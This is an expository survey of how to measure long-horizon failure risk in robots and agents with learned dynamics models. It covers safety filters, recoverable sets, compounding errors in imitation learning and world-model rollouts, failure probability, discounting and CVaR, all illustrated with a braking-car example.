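# Measuring long-horizon safety risk in sequential decisions with learned dynamics

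## Sequential decisions, learned dynamics and what counts as unsafe

Long-horizon safety risk is the risk that a system that repeatedly observes its situation and acts, such as a robot, self-driving car or software agent, will fail at some point in the future, even if its next action looks harmless. Research on this risk draws on control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering systems that change over time, and on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from experience which actions lead to good results. Measuring the risk requires predicting what will happen to the system, which requires knowing the rules by which it changes. Physics provides these rules for a pendulum, but for a robot pouring liquid or a car on a wet road, engineers usually have to estimate them from recorded data. Errors in the estimate carry over into every prediction.

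### States, actions and policies

The state, s, is a description of the system and its surroundings that is complete enough to predict what comes next. A drone's state might include its position, speed and tilt, and the positions of nearby obstacles. The action, a, is whatever the system can choose at each step, such as a motor torque. The dynamics are the rule f that gives the next state from the current state and action, s' = f(s, a). The policy, which control engineers call a controller, is the rule the system uses to choose its action. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions produced by starting in some state and applying the policy and dynamics in turn. The horizon, H, is the number of future steps over which we measure risk.

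A car driving towards a wall is a simple example with all of these parts. Its state consists of the distance d to the wall and the speed v, which is a whole number of zero or more. At each step the car changes its speed by a, which is −1, 0 or +1, and then moves closer to the wall by the new speed, so v' = v + a and d' = d − v'. A stationary car cannot brake. From d = 10 and v = 3, braking gives v = 2 and d = 8. The car fails when d is negative, so a car that stops at d = 0 has not failed.

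Real systems differ from this picture in two ways. First, chance can make the same action in the same state lead to different next states, so Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the dynamics with a third input, a disturbance w. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of methods for keeping robots safe, counts wind, motor wear and modelling error among such disturbances. Second, the state may be partly hidden. A single photograph of a car, for example, shows where it is but not how fast it is going. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, therefore defines a policy as a rule that acts on the whole history of observations and past actions, and treats a rule that reads the state directly as the special case where nothing relevant is hidden.

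### Fitting a model to recorded transitions

Suppose we don't know the braking car's rules and have only a log of past drives. Each entry in the log is a transition, which consists of a state, an action and the next state, such as (10, 3), −1 and (8, 2). Fitting a dynamics model means finding a function that predicts the next state from the state and action as accurately as possible. Control engineers have long done this and call it system identification. In the simplest case, they assume that each number in the next state is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state and action, and find the weights by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors. The braking car satisfies that assumption, since d' = d − v − a, so three sufficiently different transitions would determine its rules exactly.

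Legs, tyres and liquids do not satisfy this condition, so engineers model them with more flexible functions. Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning*, used a neural network. They started simulated walking and swimming robots in random positions, had them take random actions, and cut the recorded trajectories into transitions. They trained the network to predict the change from one state to the next, because the two states are nearly identical over a short time step and the action's small effect is hard to learn by predicting the next state directly. They also rescaled the data so that positions and velocities counted equally in the error, and added a little noise to make the model more robust. Under four hours of random movement per robot was enough to produce usable gaits.

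A model that predicts the next step accurately may still predict the tenth poorly. Nagabandi and colleagues therefore also computed an H-step error. They started the model in a recorded state, gave it the recorded actions, let it run for H steps on its own predictions, and compared the predicted states with those that actually followed. Such a run is called a rollout, a term also used for runs in the real system. Any error at one step becomes part of the input to the next. The H-step error is the one that matters for long-horizon risk, but Nagabandi and colleagues used it only for analysis and trained the model to minimise the one-step error.

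A plain neural network gives a single prediction, while a Gaussian process, which keeps a probability distribution over possible dynamics, also gives a spread that indicates how far off its prediction may be. The accuracy of that spread depends on the model's assumptions. Schoellig and colleagues note that, for a related Bayesian method, such bounds are overconfident when the functions used to build the model cannot represent the real system. Engineers can reduce how much must be learned from data by writing down the physics they know and fitting only the remainder.

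### What a world model adds

In the braking example, the state is given as two numbers, d and v. A robot with a camera receives images, and a world model has to extract a state from them. The term is used loosely, and Zhu finds it applied to dynamics models, video generators and learned simulators. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) counts a system that produces plausible video as a world model only if it predicts how the future changes with the robot's actions. In work on safety, the term usually means a model with two parts. An encoder compresses the observations into a short list of numbers, the latent state z, and a latent dynamics model predicts the next z from the current z and the action. Training pushes the predicted z towards the one that the encoder produces from the next real image. Additional training terms stop the encoder from mapping every image to the same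 z, because z would then be perfectly predictable but contain no information about the images.

World models are useful for safety because they can cover failures that nobody has an equation for. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses liquid interaction as an example, because neither analytic models nor existing simulators capture it well enough, and trains a classifier to recognise failure from the latent state. However, a world model also introduces a second source of error. Later computations cannot recover anything the encoder discards, and, as *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out, a proof about the latent state does not automatically hold for the real system.

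*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) shows how large that error can be, even in easy cases. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained three well-known kinds of world model on three simple simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, and compared the models' rollouts with what really happened. Two of the three solved their tasks even though their rollouts were already inaccurate a few steps ahead. On the cart and pole, models trained from images drifted away from the true trajectory within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time. The researchers also tried to recover physical quantities from the latent state. They recovered positions well in most conditions, with errors of 0 to 7% of those of a control trained on shuffled data. Velocity errors were higher, at 3 to 22%, and were worse with images than with direct access to the state, which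 is a problem for any system that has to brake. The tasks were deliberately minimal and do not measure how larger models would perform, but they show that a model can perform a task well without being accurate.

### Planning a few steps ahead

A system with a learned model can test actions in the model before taking them. The standard method is model predictive control. At each step, the planner searches for the sequence of H actions whose predicted trajectory scores best on the task, executes only the first action, observes the resulting state, and plans again. Nagabandi and colleagues used a very simple search that generates many random action sequences, rolls each out in the model, and keeps the best. Newer robot systems use the same loop with a more refined search. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), the goal is an image, and the score is the distance between the encoding of that image and the latent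 state predicted at the end of the plan. The planner repeatedly narrows its random sampling around promising sequences. *RoboJEPA* (2026), a family of world models trained on data from many kinds of robot, plans in much the same way.

Replanning compensates for much of the model's error, because each new plan starts from an observed state and earlier prediction errors don't accumulate. But each plan still covers only H steps. *Self-supervised Deep Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Computation Graphs for Robot Navigation* (2017) gives two reasons planners keep H small: long plans take a lot of computation, and the model is too inaccurate to make them worthwhile. The computation grows quickly even for the braking car, which has at most three actions per step and so up to 59,049 possible sequences over ten steps. Because the score excludes everything after step H, a planner with a small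 H can choose a sequence that scores well but leads to a bad outcome later.

### Margins, invariant sets and filters

The designer first defines a failure set, the states that the system must never enter. A safety margin then assigns each state a number. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), the margin is zero or more in every permitted state and negative in every failure state, and in practice it is usually the distance to the edge of the failure set. The braking car's margin is d. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) instead counts a margin of exactly zero as a failure. The margin describes only the present state, so a state with a large margin may still be unrecoverable, meaning that no sequence of actions from it avoids failure.

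Safety for all time needs a stronger notion, and control theory has one in the control-invariant set. A set of states is control-invariant if, from every state in it, some available action leads to a next state that is also in it. Repeat the argument and the system can stay inside for ever. If the set also contains no failure state, it is a safe set, and a claim about an infinite future has become a condition on single steps. (A function of the state whose stepwise conditions prove such a claim is a certificate.)

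Some safe set is usually easy to find. For the braking car, the states with v = 0 and d ≥ 0 form one, because a stopped car can stay where it is. Hsu and colleagues note that robots in general can also stay safe by not moving, but that customers may return a robot that never moves. The largest safe set is more useful. Hsu and colleagues call it the maximal safe set, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) calls it the viability kernel. It contains every state from which failure is still avoidable, so it restricts the system no more than safety requires.

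A safety filter uses such a set while the system runs. Wang and colleagues divide it into three parts: a monitor that checks whether the task policy's proposed action keeps the system safe, a fallback policy that can hold the system inside the safe set, and a rule for intervening when the check fails. The simplest rule switches to the fallback. This leaves the task policy in control for as long as possible, but the system can jerk back and forth if the policy keeps pushing against the boundary. The alternative is to substitute the safe action closest to the proposed one, which gives smoother corrections. Either way, the designer can train the task policy without regard to safety, provided that the system starts inside the safe set and the monitor's model of the dynamics is right. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) extends the idea from physical systems to dialogue, with a hypothetical assistant whose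 filter amends its advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl before the user is harmed.

### Three separate questions

Talk of a system's "risk" tends to run together three questions that have different answers and need different methods.

The probability of failure depends on the policy, the horizon and the randomness involved. If the braking car follows a fixed policy without randomness, the probability is either zero or one, but on an icy road it can be anywhere between. How reassuring a small probability should be depends on the stakes. Hsu and colleagues accept occasional failures in a robot vacuum cleaner, but warn that in driving, a statistical assessment can miss the rare, extreme events that matter most.

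Whether failure can still be avoided depends only on the best available actions, not on the current policy. A reckless driver may be almost certain to crash from a state in which firm braking would prevent the crash. The probability of a crash is then high, but the state is recoverable, so the solution is to replace the driver's action, whereas in an unrecoverable state it would be too late to intervene.

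In *Lyapunov Density Models*, Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022) start from the observation that learned models predict reliably only near their training data. Away from that data, a planner can do worse than guess, because it searches for high scores and will find places where the model's errors look like good results. This problem is known as model exploitation. They call a state-action pair in-distribution when its density in the training data exceeds a chosen threshold, and they concede that meeting this minimum requirement does not guarantee an accurate prediction. The requirement is a constant difficulty in safety work, because people collecting data have good reason to avoid failures, so the data may contain few examples of the events that are most important to predict. A network fitted to drives at speeds of up to 3 will still return a next state for a car at speed 12, with no indication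 that the prediction is a guess.

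## Why a check on the next step is not enough

The simplest safety check predicts the next state and tests whether its safety margin is at least zero. A system can pass this check at every step and still be heading for failure, for three reasons. The next state may be safe but unrecoverable. A low probability of failure at each step does not determine the probability of failure over a thousand steps. Small errors in the policy or the dynamics model can grow because each one changes the states that follow. This section discusses unrecoverable states first because they are a problem even when engineers know the dynamics exactly.

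### States that are safe but already lost

Suppose the braking car is at distance 5 from the wall with speed 4, and brakes as hard as it can.

| Step | Speed v | Distance d | Distance needed to stop | Spare distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

After one step d = 2, so a one-step check passes the starting state. After two steps d = 0, which still counts as safe, so a two-step check passes it too. Only a three-step check detects the collision. The car braked fully throughout, so no other actions would have prevented it, and the starting state was already unrecoverable.

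The fourth column is based on the car's shortest stopping distance. Under full braking from speed v, the car covers v − 1 in the first step, v − 2 in the second, and so on down to 0, for a total of v(v − 1)/2. No other sequence of actions stops the car in a shorter distance, because its speed can fall by at most one per step and it never moves backwards. The car can therefore avoid the wall exactly when d is at least v(v − 1)/2. In the table, d looks acceptable until the final step, but the spare distance is −1 from the start and stays at −1 under full braking.

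How far ahead a check must look depends on the state. If the car is one unit short of its stopping distance, full braking ends in a collision at step v − 1. From speed 12 and distance 65, the collision comes at the eleventh step, so a ten-step check misses it. A ten-step check is sufficient for this car up to speed 11 but unreliable at higher speeds. For most real systems, nobody has a formula for the number of steps needed.

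A safety filter that tests only the next margin intervenes too late for the same reason. If a task policy always accelerates, starting from d = 10 and v = 3, its first action leads to d = 6 and v = 4, and its second to d = 1 and v = 5. Both states have positive margins, so the filter allows both actions. At the next step, even full braking takes the car to d = −3. The filter needed to intervene at d = 6, where the car had exactly its stopping distance left.

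Checking whether the next state is in the recoverable set would have worked. At d = 6 and v = 4, accelerating leads to d = 1, where stopping takes a distance of 10, and holding the speed leads to d = 2, where stopping takes 6. Braking leads to d = 3 and v = 3, where stopping takes exactly 3, so the filter would have chosen to brake. Braking from any recoverable state leads to another recoverable state, which makes the set control-invariant. A one-step check is therefore enough if it uses the right set, but finding that set requires reasoning about the whole future. A limit on data density has the same weakness as a limit on distance, because a planner can satisfy it now and later have no action that satisfies it. Kang and colleagues built Lyapunov density models to solve this problem.

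The recoverable set also depends on the dynamics, so an error in a learned model moves the set's boundary. Suppose the road is so slippery that the brakes fail on the first step, work on the second, and keep alternating. The stopping distance then rises from v(v − 1)/2 to v², which at speed 4 is 16 instead of 6. A model fitted to drives on dry roads would wrongly classify every distance from 6 to 15 as recoverable at that speed.

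### A small risk at each step

Engineers often test a policy on many single steps. Suppose it fails at one step in a thousand, and they want to know how likely it is to fail at least once in a run of 1,000 steps. If failures at different steps are independent, the probability is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Without independence, it could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%.

If the failure probability is 0.1% at each step of a 1,000-step run, the share of runs that contain a failure can be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. Suppose that one car in a thousand leaves the factory with a dead sensor and fails at every step, while the other cars never fail. Then 0.1% of cars are failing at any given step, and 0.1% of runs contain a failure. Now suppose that every car fails exactly once per run, at a random step. The failure probability at each step is still 0.1%, but every run contains a failure. The share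 can't be higher than the sum of the probabilities at the individual steps, a rule known as the union bound, and here that sum is 100%.

The figure of 63% would be correct if 0.001 were the probability of failing at each step given everything that had happened in the run so far, because the probabilities of surviving each step would then multiply. But a test on steps pooled from many runs measures an average over all histories. Engineers have to count failures by run to learn whether they cluster in a few runs or spread across many.

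Most statistical learning relies on the assumption that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that knowing one example does not help to predict another and that all examples come from the same probability distribution. A program that labels photographs can roughly satisfy this assumption, because its label for one photograph does not affect which photograph comes next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that acting violates the assumption, because a policy's actions affect the states it will encounter. A car that brakes slightly late is closer to the wall and moving faster at the next step than the driver in the training data would have been. Its new state depends on its earlier mistake, and the training data may hardly cover that state.

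Dependence also reduces the amount of evidence in a log. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) explain in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that training on longer drives need not produce a more accurate policy. For the usual training losses, the best general guarantee on a policy's error improves with the number of trajectories but not with their length, because the samples within a trajectory depend on one another. In the worst case, the million transitions in a thousand drives of 1,000 steps provide no more evidence than a thousand independent examples.

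### How mistakes compound in imitation

Researchers have analysed how errors grow in most detail for imitation learning, in which a policy learns by copying an expert's recorded actions. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Suppose the resulting policy differs from the expert in a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits, and that each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell proved that over H steps the policy's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most εH². With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, this bound is 10, out of a maximum total penalty of 100. If mistakes had no effect on later states, the excess would be at most εH, or 0.1.

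*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives an informal derivation. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the policy cannot recover, it incurs the full penalty in each of the H − t + 1 steps from t onward. Multiplying the probability by the total penalty and summing over t gives about 4.9 in the example, within the bound of 10. The horizon enters twice because a longer run has more opportunities for a first mistake and more steps on which that mistake can be penalized.

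Many mistakes are less serious than this. Ross and colleagues therefore define a number u, the most that a single departure from the expert's action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the policy's error rate is ε in the states it visits itself, its excess cost is at most uεH. This bound grows in proportion to H when the expert can correct any mistake within a few steps. When a mistake can ruin the rest of the run, u can be as large as H, and the bound is again quadratic in H. For the braking car at speed 4, one step without braking leaves plenty of room to stop at distance 20 but makes a collision unavoidable at distance 6.

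The factor u multiplies the policy's error rate in the states it reaches itself, and behaviour cloning never measures that rate. Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to reduce it. DAgger runs the learned policy, asks the expert for the right action in each state the policy reaches, adds the answers to the training data, retrains the policy and repeats. This teaches the policy what to do after its own mistakes. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros. The procedure is harder to use with a real vehicle, because an imperfect policy has to drive into states where mistakes are dangerous, and an expert has to be available to label them.

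It took a decade to establish that, when the dynamics are unknown, quadratic growth is a property of the problem and not only of behaviour cloning. Ross and Bagnell had supported their bound with an example, but Rajaraman and colleagues observed that behaviour cloning solves it perfectly after a single demonstration. They then proved that for any learner that is not given the dynamics, there is a problem on which it falls short of the expert by an amount of order |S|H²/N, where |S| is the number of states and N the number of expert trajectories. Letting the learner query the expert during N practice runs does not help in the worst case. In a state it has never visited, the learner has no information about what the expert would do or where any action leads.

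Knowing the dynamics helps. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) proved in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* that the best achievable growth is then H^1.5, because the learner can plan a way back from its mistakes. In their example, a learner whose car has left the road can get back only if it knows how the car responds to its actions.

Foster and colleagues took a different approach and changed the training loss. They used the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. They proved that behaviour cloning with this loss falls short of a deterministic expert by at most an amount of order R log|Π|/n, where R is the range of the total reward over a run, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from, and n is the number of demonstrations. The horizon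 H does not appear in this formula, but if every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R equals H and the bound grows linearly with H. In a safety problem where the only penalty is a single penalty of 1 for failing at any point, R is 1, and the bound on the extra probability of failure doesn't grow with the horizon.

The result requires that the expert's policy be among those the learner can choose from, and that the policy use the same parameters at every step. If the learner fits a separate rule for each step, the extra factor of H returns, which is why the theorem does not contradict the quadratic lower bound. If the expert acts at random and every step earns a reward, quadratic growth is in general unavoidable. The bound only compares the policy with the expert, so it does not measure how often the expert fails. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot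 and an Atari game. As they lengthened the runs and rescaled the reward, the shortfall stayed level or fell slightly. Results for text generation were similar but less clear.

### Steering angles are harder to copy than chess moves

The bounds of Ross and Bagnell and of Foster and colleagues rely on the policy choosing exactly the expert's action most of the time. That is reasonable when the action is a chess move or a word, but not when it is a steering angle. If the expert steers by 3 degrees and the policy by 3.001, the actions differ, so a policy that is slightly off everywhere has an error rate of 100%. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) points out that a learner with n noise-free examples can estimate a well-behaved function to within about 1/n and still have no chance of matching it exactly at a new point. The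 paper therefore measures error as the distance between the policy's action and the expert's.

In their main theorem, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a large class of learned policies can fail even in systems that ought to be easy to control. In these systems, the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when nobody acts and when the expert is in charge, and the expert's policy is smooth and deterministic. Yet for some such problems, the error during execution over H steps is at least of order 1.05^H times the error achievable on the expert's own states, up to a fixed ceiling. Over 100 steps that factor is about 131. The theorem covers policies that respond smoothly to the current state alone and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. It holds for any algorithm that learns such a policy only from recorded data.

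The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Their demonstrations look identical, but each expert's policy would destabilise the other's system. Simchowitz and colleagues also give a simpler version, in which the policy should keep a single number x near zero. The number changes according to x' = ξρx + u, where u is the action, ρ is greater than 1, and ξ is either +1 or −1, but the learner does not know which. Unlike the systems in the theorem, this one is unstable if left alone. Close to zero, any smooth policy that takes no action at x = 0 is approximately u = kx for some fixed k. Take ρ = 1.1. With k = −1.1, the policy removes the error in one step if ξ = +1, but if ξ = −1 it produces x' = −2.2x, and the error more than doubles at every step. No value of k works for both signs. A learner that knew the dynamics could restrict itself to policies that stabilise the system.

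In the same example, other kinds of policy can avoid this problem. A policy that alternates between k = −1.1 and k = +1.1 brings x to zero within two steps, whichever sign is correct. A policy that picks between the two values at random has an even chance of removing the error at each step, but each wrong guess multiplies the error by 2.2. After five steps, 31 runs in 32 have no error left, and the remaining run has an error about 52 times its original size. The average error has grown by a factor of only 1.6, so it would be a poor guide to the risk of a serious failure.

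Two techniques popular in robotics work in related ways. With action chunking, the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out without checking the state in between, so a stable system has time to damp an error before the policy can react to it and make it worse. A diffusion policy produces each action by gradually refining random noise, and its randomness can vary from state to state. Simchowitz and colleagues tried both on the stable system from their proof. The error of plain behaviour cloning grew rapidly during the run, the diffusion policy did better, and chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. Purely random actions outperformed every learned policy because this system settles by itself.

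As training continued in that experiment, the behaviour-cloning policy became more accurate on held-out expert data, but its error in actual runs increased. An engineer who watched only the held-out error, which is a one-step check, would have kept training and made the policy worse.

Better data can also prevent exponential growth in error. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error of behaviour cloning grows only in proportion to H if the expert stabilises the system, the policies are smooth, and the demonstrations cover a wide enough spread of states around the expert's usual path. Adding noise to the expert's actions is one way to get this spread. If the system is unstable without the expert's control and the demonstrations lack this coverage, no policy or algorithm can rule out growth of order 2^H when the state has enough dimensions (about 43 for 100 steps).

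These worst-case theorems prove that bad problems exist, not that they are common. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiments also has continuous actions, yet its shortfall did not grow with the length of the run. But the theorems do show that a policy's accuracy on an expert's states is not enough to infer its safety over a long run.

### How errors grow in a model's rollouts

A learned dynamics model has a similar problem even if the policy is perfect, because each step of a rollout starts from the previous prediction. Suppose that from any real state on the trajectory, the model's prediction of the next state is wrong by at most ε. Suppose also that when the model starts from two different states and takes the same action, the gap between its predictions is at most L times the gap between the starting states. L is called the model's Lipschitz constant. After one step, the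 error is at most ε. The second step starts from a state that is wrong by up to ε, which contributes at most Lε, and the model adds a new error of at most ε. The total is at most ε(1 + L). Repeating the argument gives the bound after H steps:

error ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1))

*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (Song, Wang and Li, 2026) gives the same bound for world models, with the error measured in the latent state. The bound depends heavily on L. With ε = 0.01 and H = 50, it is about 0.10 for L = 0.9, 0.5 for L = 1 and 11.6 for L = 1.1.

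Stable dynamics limit the total error because old errors fade. With L = 0.9, each error shrinks by a tenth at every step, and the total never exceeds ε/(1 − L) = 0.1, however long the rollout. With L = 1, old errors persist and new ones add to them at a constant rate. With L = 1.1, the earliest errors grow to dominate the total, and improving the model helps little. If ε is cut to a tenth, the bound still reaches 11.6 at step 74 instead of step 50.

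Errors can still grow in a stable system if the policy chooses its actions from the predicted states. A wrong state then leads to a wrong action, so the relevant L is that of the model and policy together. This L can exceed 1 even if the system would damp errors on its own, which is how the policies in Simchowitz and colleagues' theorem fail.

The actual error can be far below the bound. Suppose a model of the braking car makes each new speed 0.01 too low and otherwise follows the car's rules. After 50 steps its speed is wrong by 0.5 and its distance by 12.75, because every error in speed carries over into all later distances. L for this car is about 1.62, measured by ordinary distance in the plane of d and v, so the bound after 50 steps is in the hundreds of millions. The actual error grows with the square of the number of steps, not exponentially. An error of this size is still dangerous,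 because the model places the car 12.75 further from the wall than it really is.

Because theoretical bounds can be this loose, researchers also measure rollout errors directly. *SkyJEPA* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such measurements for models of a quadrotor, a small drone with four propellers. Each model was run once on its own predictions and once with the true past states supplied at every step, and the first error was divided by the second. A ratio of 1 means that feeding predictions back into the model adds no error. For a network that predicts the drone's state directly, the ratio passed 1 after about 12 steps and reached roughly 2.4 at step 60, which is three seconds of flight. For a latent world model, it reached only about 1.4.

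A low ratio does not make a model accurate, because a model that predicts single steps badly can also have a ratio close to 1. In the same experiments, the remaining error depended greatly on what the designers built into the model. The direct predictor had an average position error of 8.80 metres. The latent model reduced it to 5.56 metres with an ordinary network translating the latent state back into positions and angles. When Rao and colleagues replaced that network with one that only corrects a set of basic equations of motion, the error fell to 1.43 metres, so most of the improvement over the direct predictor came from physics that the model did not have to learn.

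Training can target longer rollouts too. In *Semigroup-JEPA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on its own five-step predictions instead of single steps. In 44-step rollouts of a square object falling and bouncing in a box, its errors were 31 to 48% lower than those of DINO-WM, an existing world model. The advantage was less consistent for triangles, and DINO-WM predicted their rotation slightly better. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to asymmetric collisions, which amplify small errors. Song and colleagues avoid feeding predictions back into the model. Their model takes a whole sequence of actions and predicts all the resulting states in one pass. This removes the repeated multiplication by L, but the model still has to learn to predict the last state accurately from many steps away.

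Frequent replanning protects a controller from much of this error, but it helps less with measuring risk. To estimate whether the system will fail by step 50 while there may still be time to act, we have to use the model's current prediction for that step. The estimate therefore needs an error margin calibrated for 50-step predictions rather than single-step ones.

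## Failure probability, expected cost and tail risk over a horizon

If every failure is equally bad, the number to report is the probability that the system fails within H steps, together with the starting state, the policy and H. If some failures are much worse than others, each outcome also needs a cost, and engineers have to decide whether to average that cost over all runs or only over the worst ones.

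### Computing the probability of failure backwards

Write p_H(s) for the probability that a system starting in state s and following a fixed policy reaches a negative safety margin within H steps. With no steps left, only the present state matters, so p_0(s) is 1 if s is a failure and 0 otherwise. For longer horizons, p_H(s) is still 1 if s is already a failure. In every other state it is the average of the shorter-horizon risk over the possible next states:

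p_H(s) = E[p_(H−1)(s')]

The calculation runs backwards from the end of the horizon. It first computes the one-step risk of every state, then uses those values to compute the two-step risks, and so on.

Suppose the braking car's brakes work with probability 0.9 at each step, and otherwise its speed stays the same. The policy brakes until the car stops. For d = 6 and v = 4, where the car has exactly its stopping distance left, the recursion gives the following risks.

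| State (d, v) | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| (1, 2) | 10% | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| (3, 3) | 0% | 19% | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| (0, 3) or (2, 4) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| (6, 4) | 0% | 10% | 27.1% | 34.4% |

From (6, 4) the car moves to (3, 3) if the brakes act and to (2, 4) if they don't. Neither state is a failure, so the one-step risk is 0. But from (2, 4) even working brakes take the car to d = −1. The two-step risk is therefore 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 10%, the three-step risk is 0.9 × 0.19 + 0.1 × 1 = 27.1%, and the four-step risk is 0.9 × 0.271 + 0.1 × 1 = 34.4%. The risk rises no further, because after four steps the car has either stopped or hit the wall. Starting from d = 10 instead of d = 6 would reduce the eventual risk to 5.4%, because the car could then survive one brake failure at any speed.

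We find the lowest achievable risk by choosing the action with the lowest average at each step of the recursion. At (6, 4) this risk is still 34.4%, because any action other than braking makes a collision certain.

Tables like this become too large to compute once the state contains more than a few numbers. Engineers can instead run the policy many times in the model and count the runs that fail. With 1,000 runs, an estimate of 34.4% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Estimating the risk of rare failures takes far more runs, because if the true risk is one in 10,000, then 1,000 runs will contain no failure about 90% of the time.

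Errors in the dynamics model affect both methods. If the learned brake reliability is 0.95, the four-step risk comes out at 18.5%, little more than half the true value. Extra rollouts make this estimate more precise but don't correct the error.

### Adding up costs

Expected cumulative cost assigns a cost c to each step, adds up the costs over a run, and averages the total over runs:

J = E[c_0 + c_1 + … + c_H]

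*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses a cost of 1 for a failure and 0 for everything else, and ends the run when a failure occurs. J is then the probability of failure. If runs continue after a failure, J is instead the expected number of failing steps, which can be the same for systems with very different probabilities of failure. Both fleets of cars in the previous section have a J of 1 over 1,000 steps, but 0.1% of runs contain a failure in one fleet and 100% in the other.

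Reinforcement learning usually works with a discounted version, which multiplies each cost by a power of a number γ between 0 and 1:

J_γ = E[c_0 + γc_1 + γ²c_2 + …]

Discounting keeps the sum finite without a fixed horizon. It has the same effect as assuming that each run ends with probability 1 − γ after every step, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to an average run of about 100 steps. A robot that chooses 50 actions a second reaches step 500 in ten seconds, but a failure at that step has a weight of only 0.99^500, or 0.66%.

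Discounting can rank policies in the wrong order. With γ = 0.99 and a cost of 1 for failure, a policy that always fails at step 500 has an expected discounted cost of 0.0066, while one that fails immediately in 1% of runs and never in the rest has a cost of 0.01. The first policy looks safer, although it fails in every run. Giving step 500 half the weight of the present would require γ of about 0.9986. A discounted cost can be useful for training, but reporting it as the probability of failure over a long run would be misleading.

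### Averaging only the worst outcomes

An average over all runs can also hide rare disasters. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages the cost over only the worst fraction α of outcomes. It equals the ordinary mean when α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α approaches 0.

Suppose a cautious driving policy always arrives 3 minutes late. A faster policy arrives 1 minute late in 95% of runs, but in the other 5% it damages the car, which counts as arriving 21 minutes late. The faster policy has the lower mean cost, at 2 minutes against 3. But its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 11 minutes, because half of its worst 10% of runs count as 21 minutes late and the other half are 1 minute late. The cautious policy's CVaR is still 3 minutes, so CVaR reverses the ranking.

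Value at risk, an older measure, is the cost that only a share α of runs exceed. For the faster policy at α = 0.1 it is 1 minute, because fewer than 10% of runs cost more than that. It would be the same if the damage cost 21,000 minutes. CVaR takes the size of those losses into account, and engineers can compute it without sorting outcomes from the formula

CVaR_α(Z) = min over τ of { τ + E[max(Z − τ, 0)]/α }

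where Z is the total cost. A value of τ that achieves the minimum is the value at risk.

CVaR adds little to failure probability when all failures are equally bad. If a failure has cost 1 and every other outcome has cost 0, the CVaR of a policy with failure probability p is p/α, up to a maximum of 1. CVaR therefore ranks policies exactly as p does until p reaches α, and all policies with a higher p have the same CVaR. At α = 0.1, the car with a 34.4% risk has the same CVaR as a car that is certain to crash.

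The sensitivity to extreme losses also makes CVaR hard to estimate. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, prove that if costs have no upper limit, an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can change CVaR by any amount. Suppose a model wrongly gives the cautious policy a 0.1% chance of costing 10,000 minutes. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 jumps from 3 to about 103, while its value at risk stays at 3. Shapiro and Li acknowledge that some researchers consider this sensitivity an advantage, since a real risk of a huge loss ought to matter. But with a learned dynamics model, CVaR depends most on the rare events for which the model has the least data. Setting a maximum cost limits how much such errors can change CVaR. Reporting the number of rollouts also helps, because CVaR at α = 0.01 from 1,000 rollouts is an average of only ten of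 them.

### Plans that a tail measure later rejects

CVaR has another problem when a system makes decisions in sequence. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example in which outcomes are scores and the worst tenth are the lowest scores. After a first action, the system has a 90% chance of scoring 2 and a 10% chance of reaching state B, where it makes a second decision. At B it can take a certain score of 0, or gamble on a 90% chance of 1 and a 10% chance of −2.

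Before the first action, a system using CVaR with α = 0.1 chooses the plan that gambles at B. The worst tenth of outcomes are all the outcomes at B, where the gamble scores 0.7 on average and the safe choice always scores 0. But if the system reaches B and applies the same measure again, it averages only the worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes, all of which are −2, so it switches to the safe choice.

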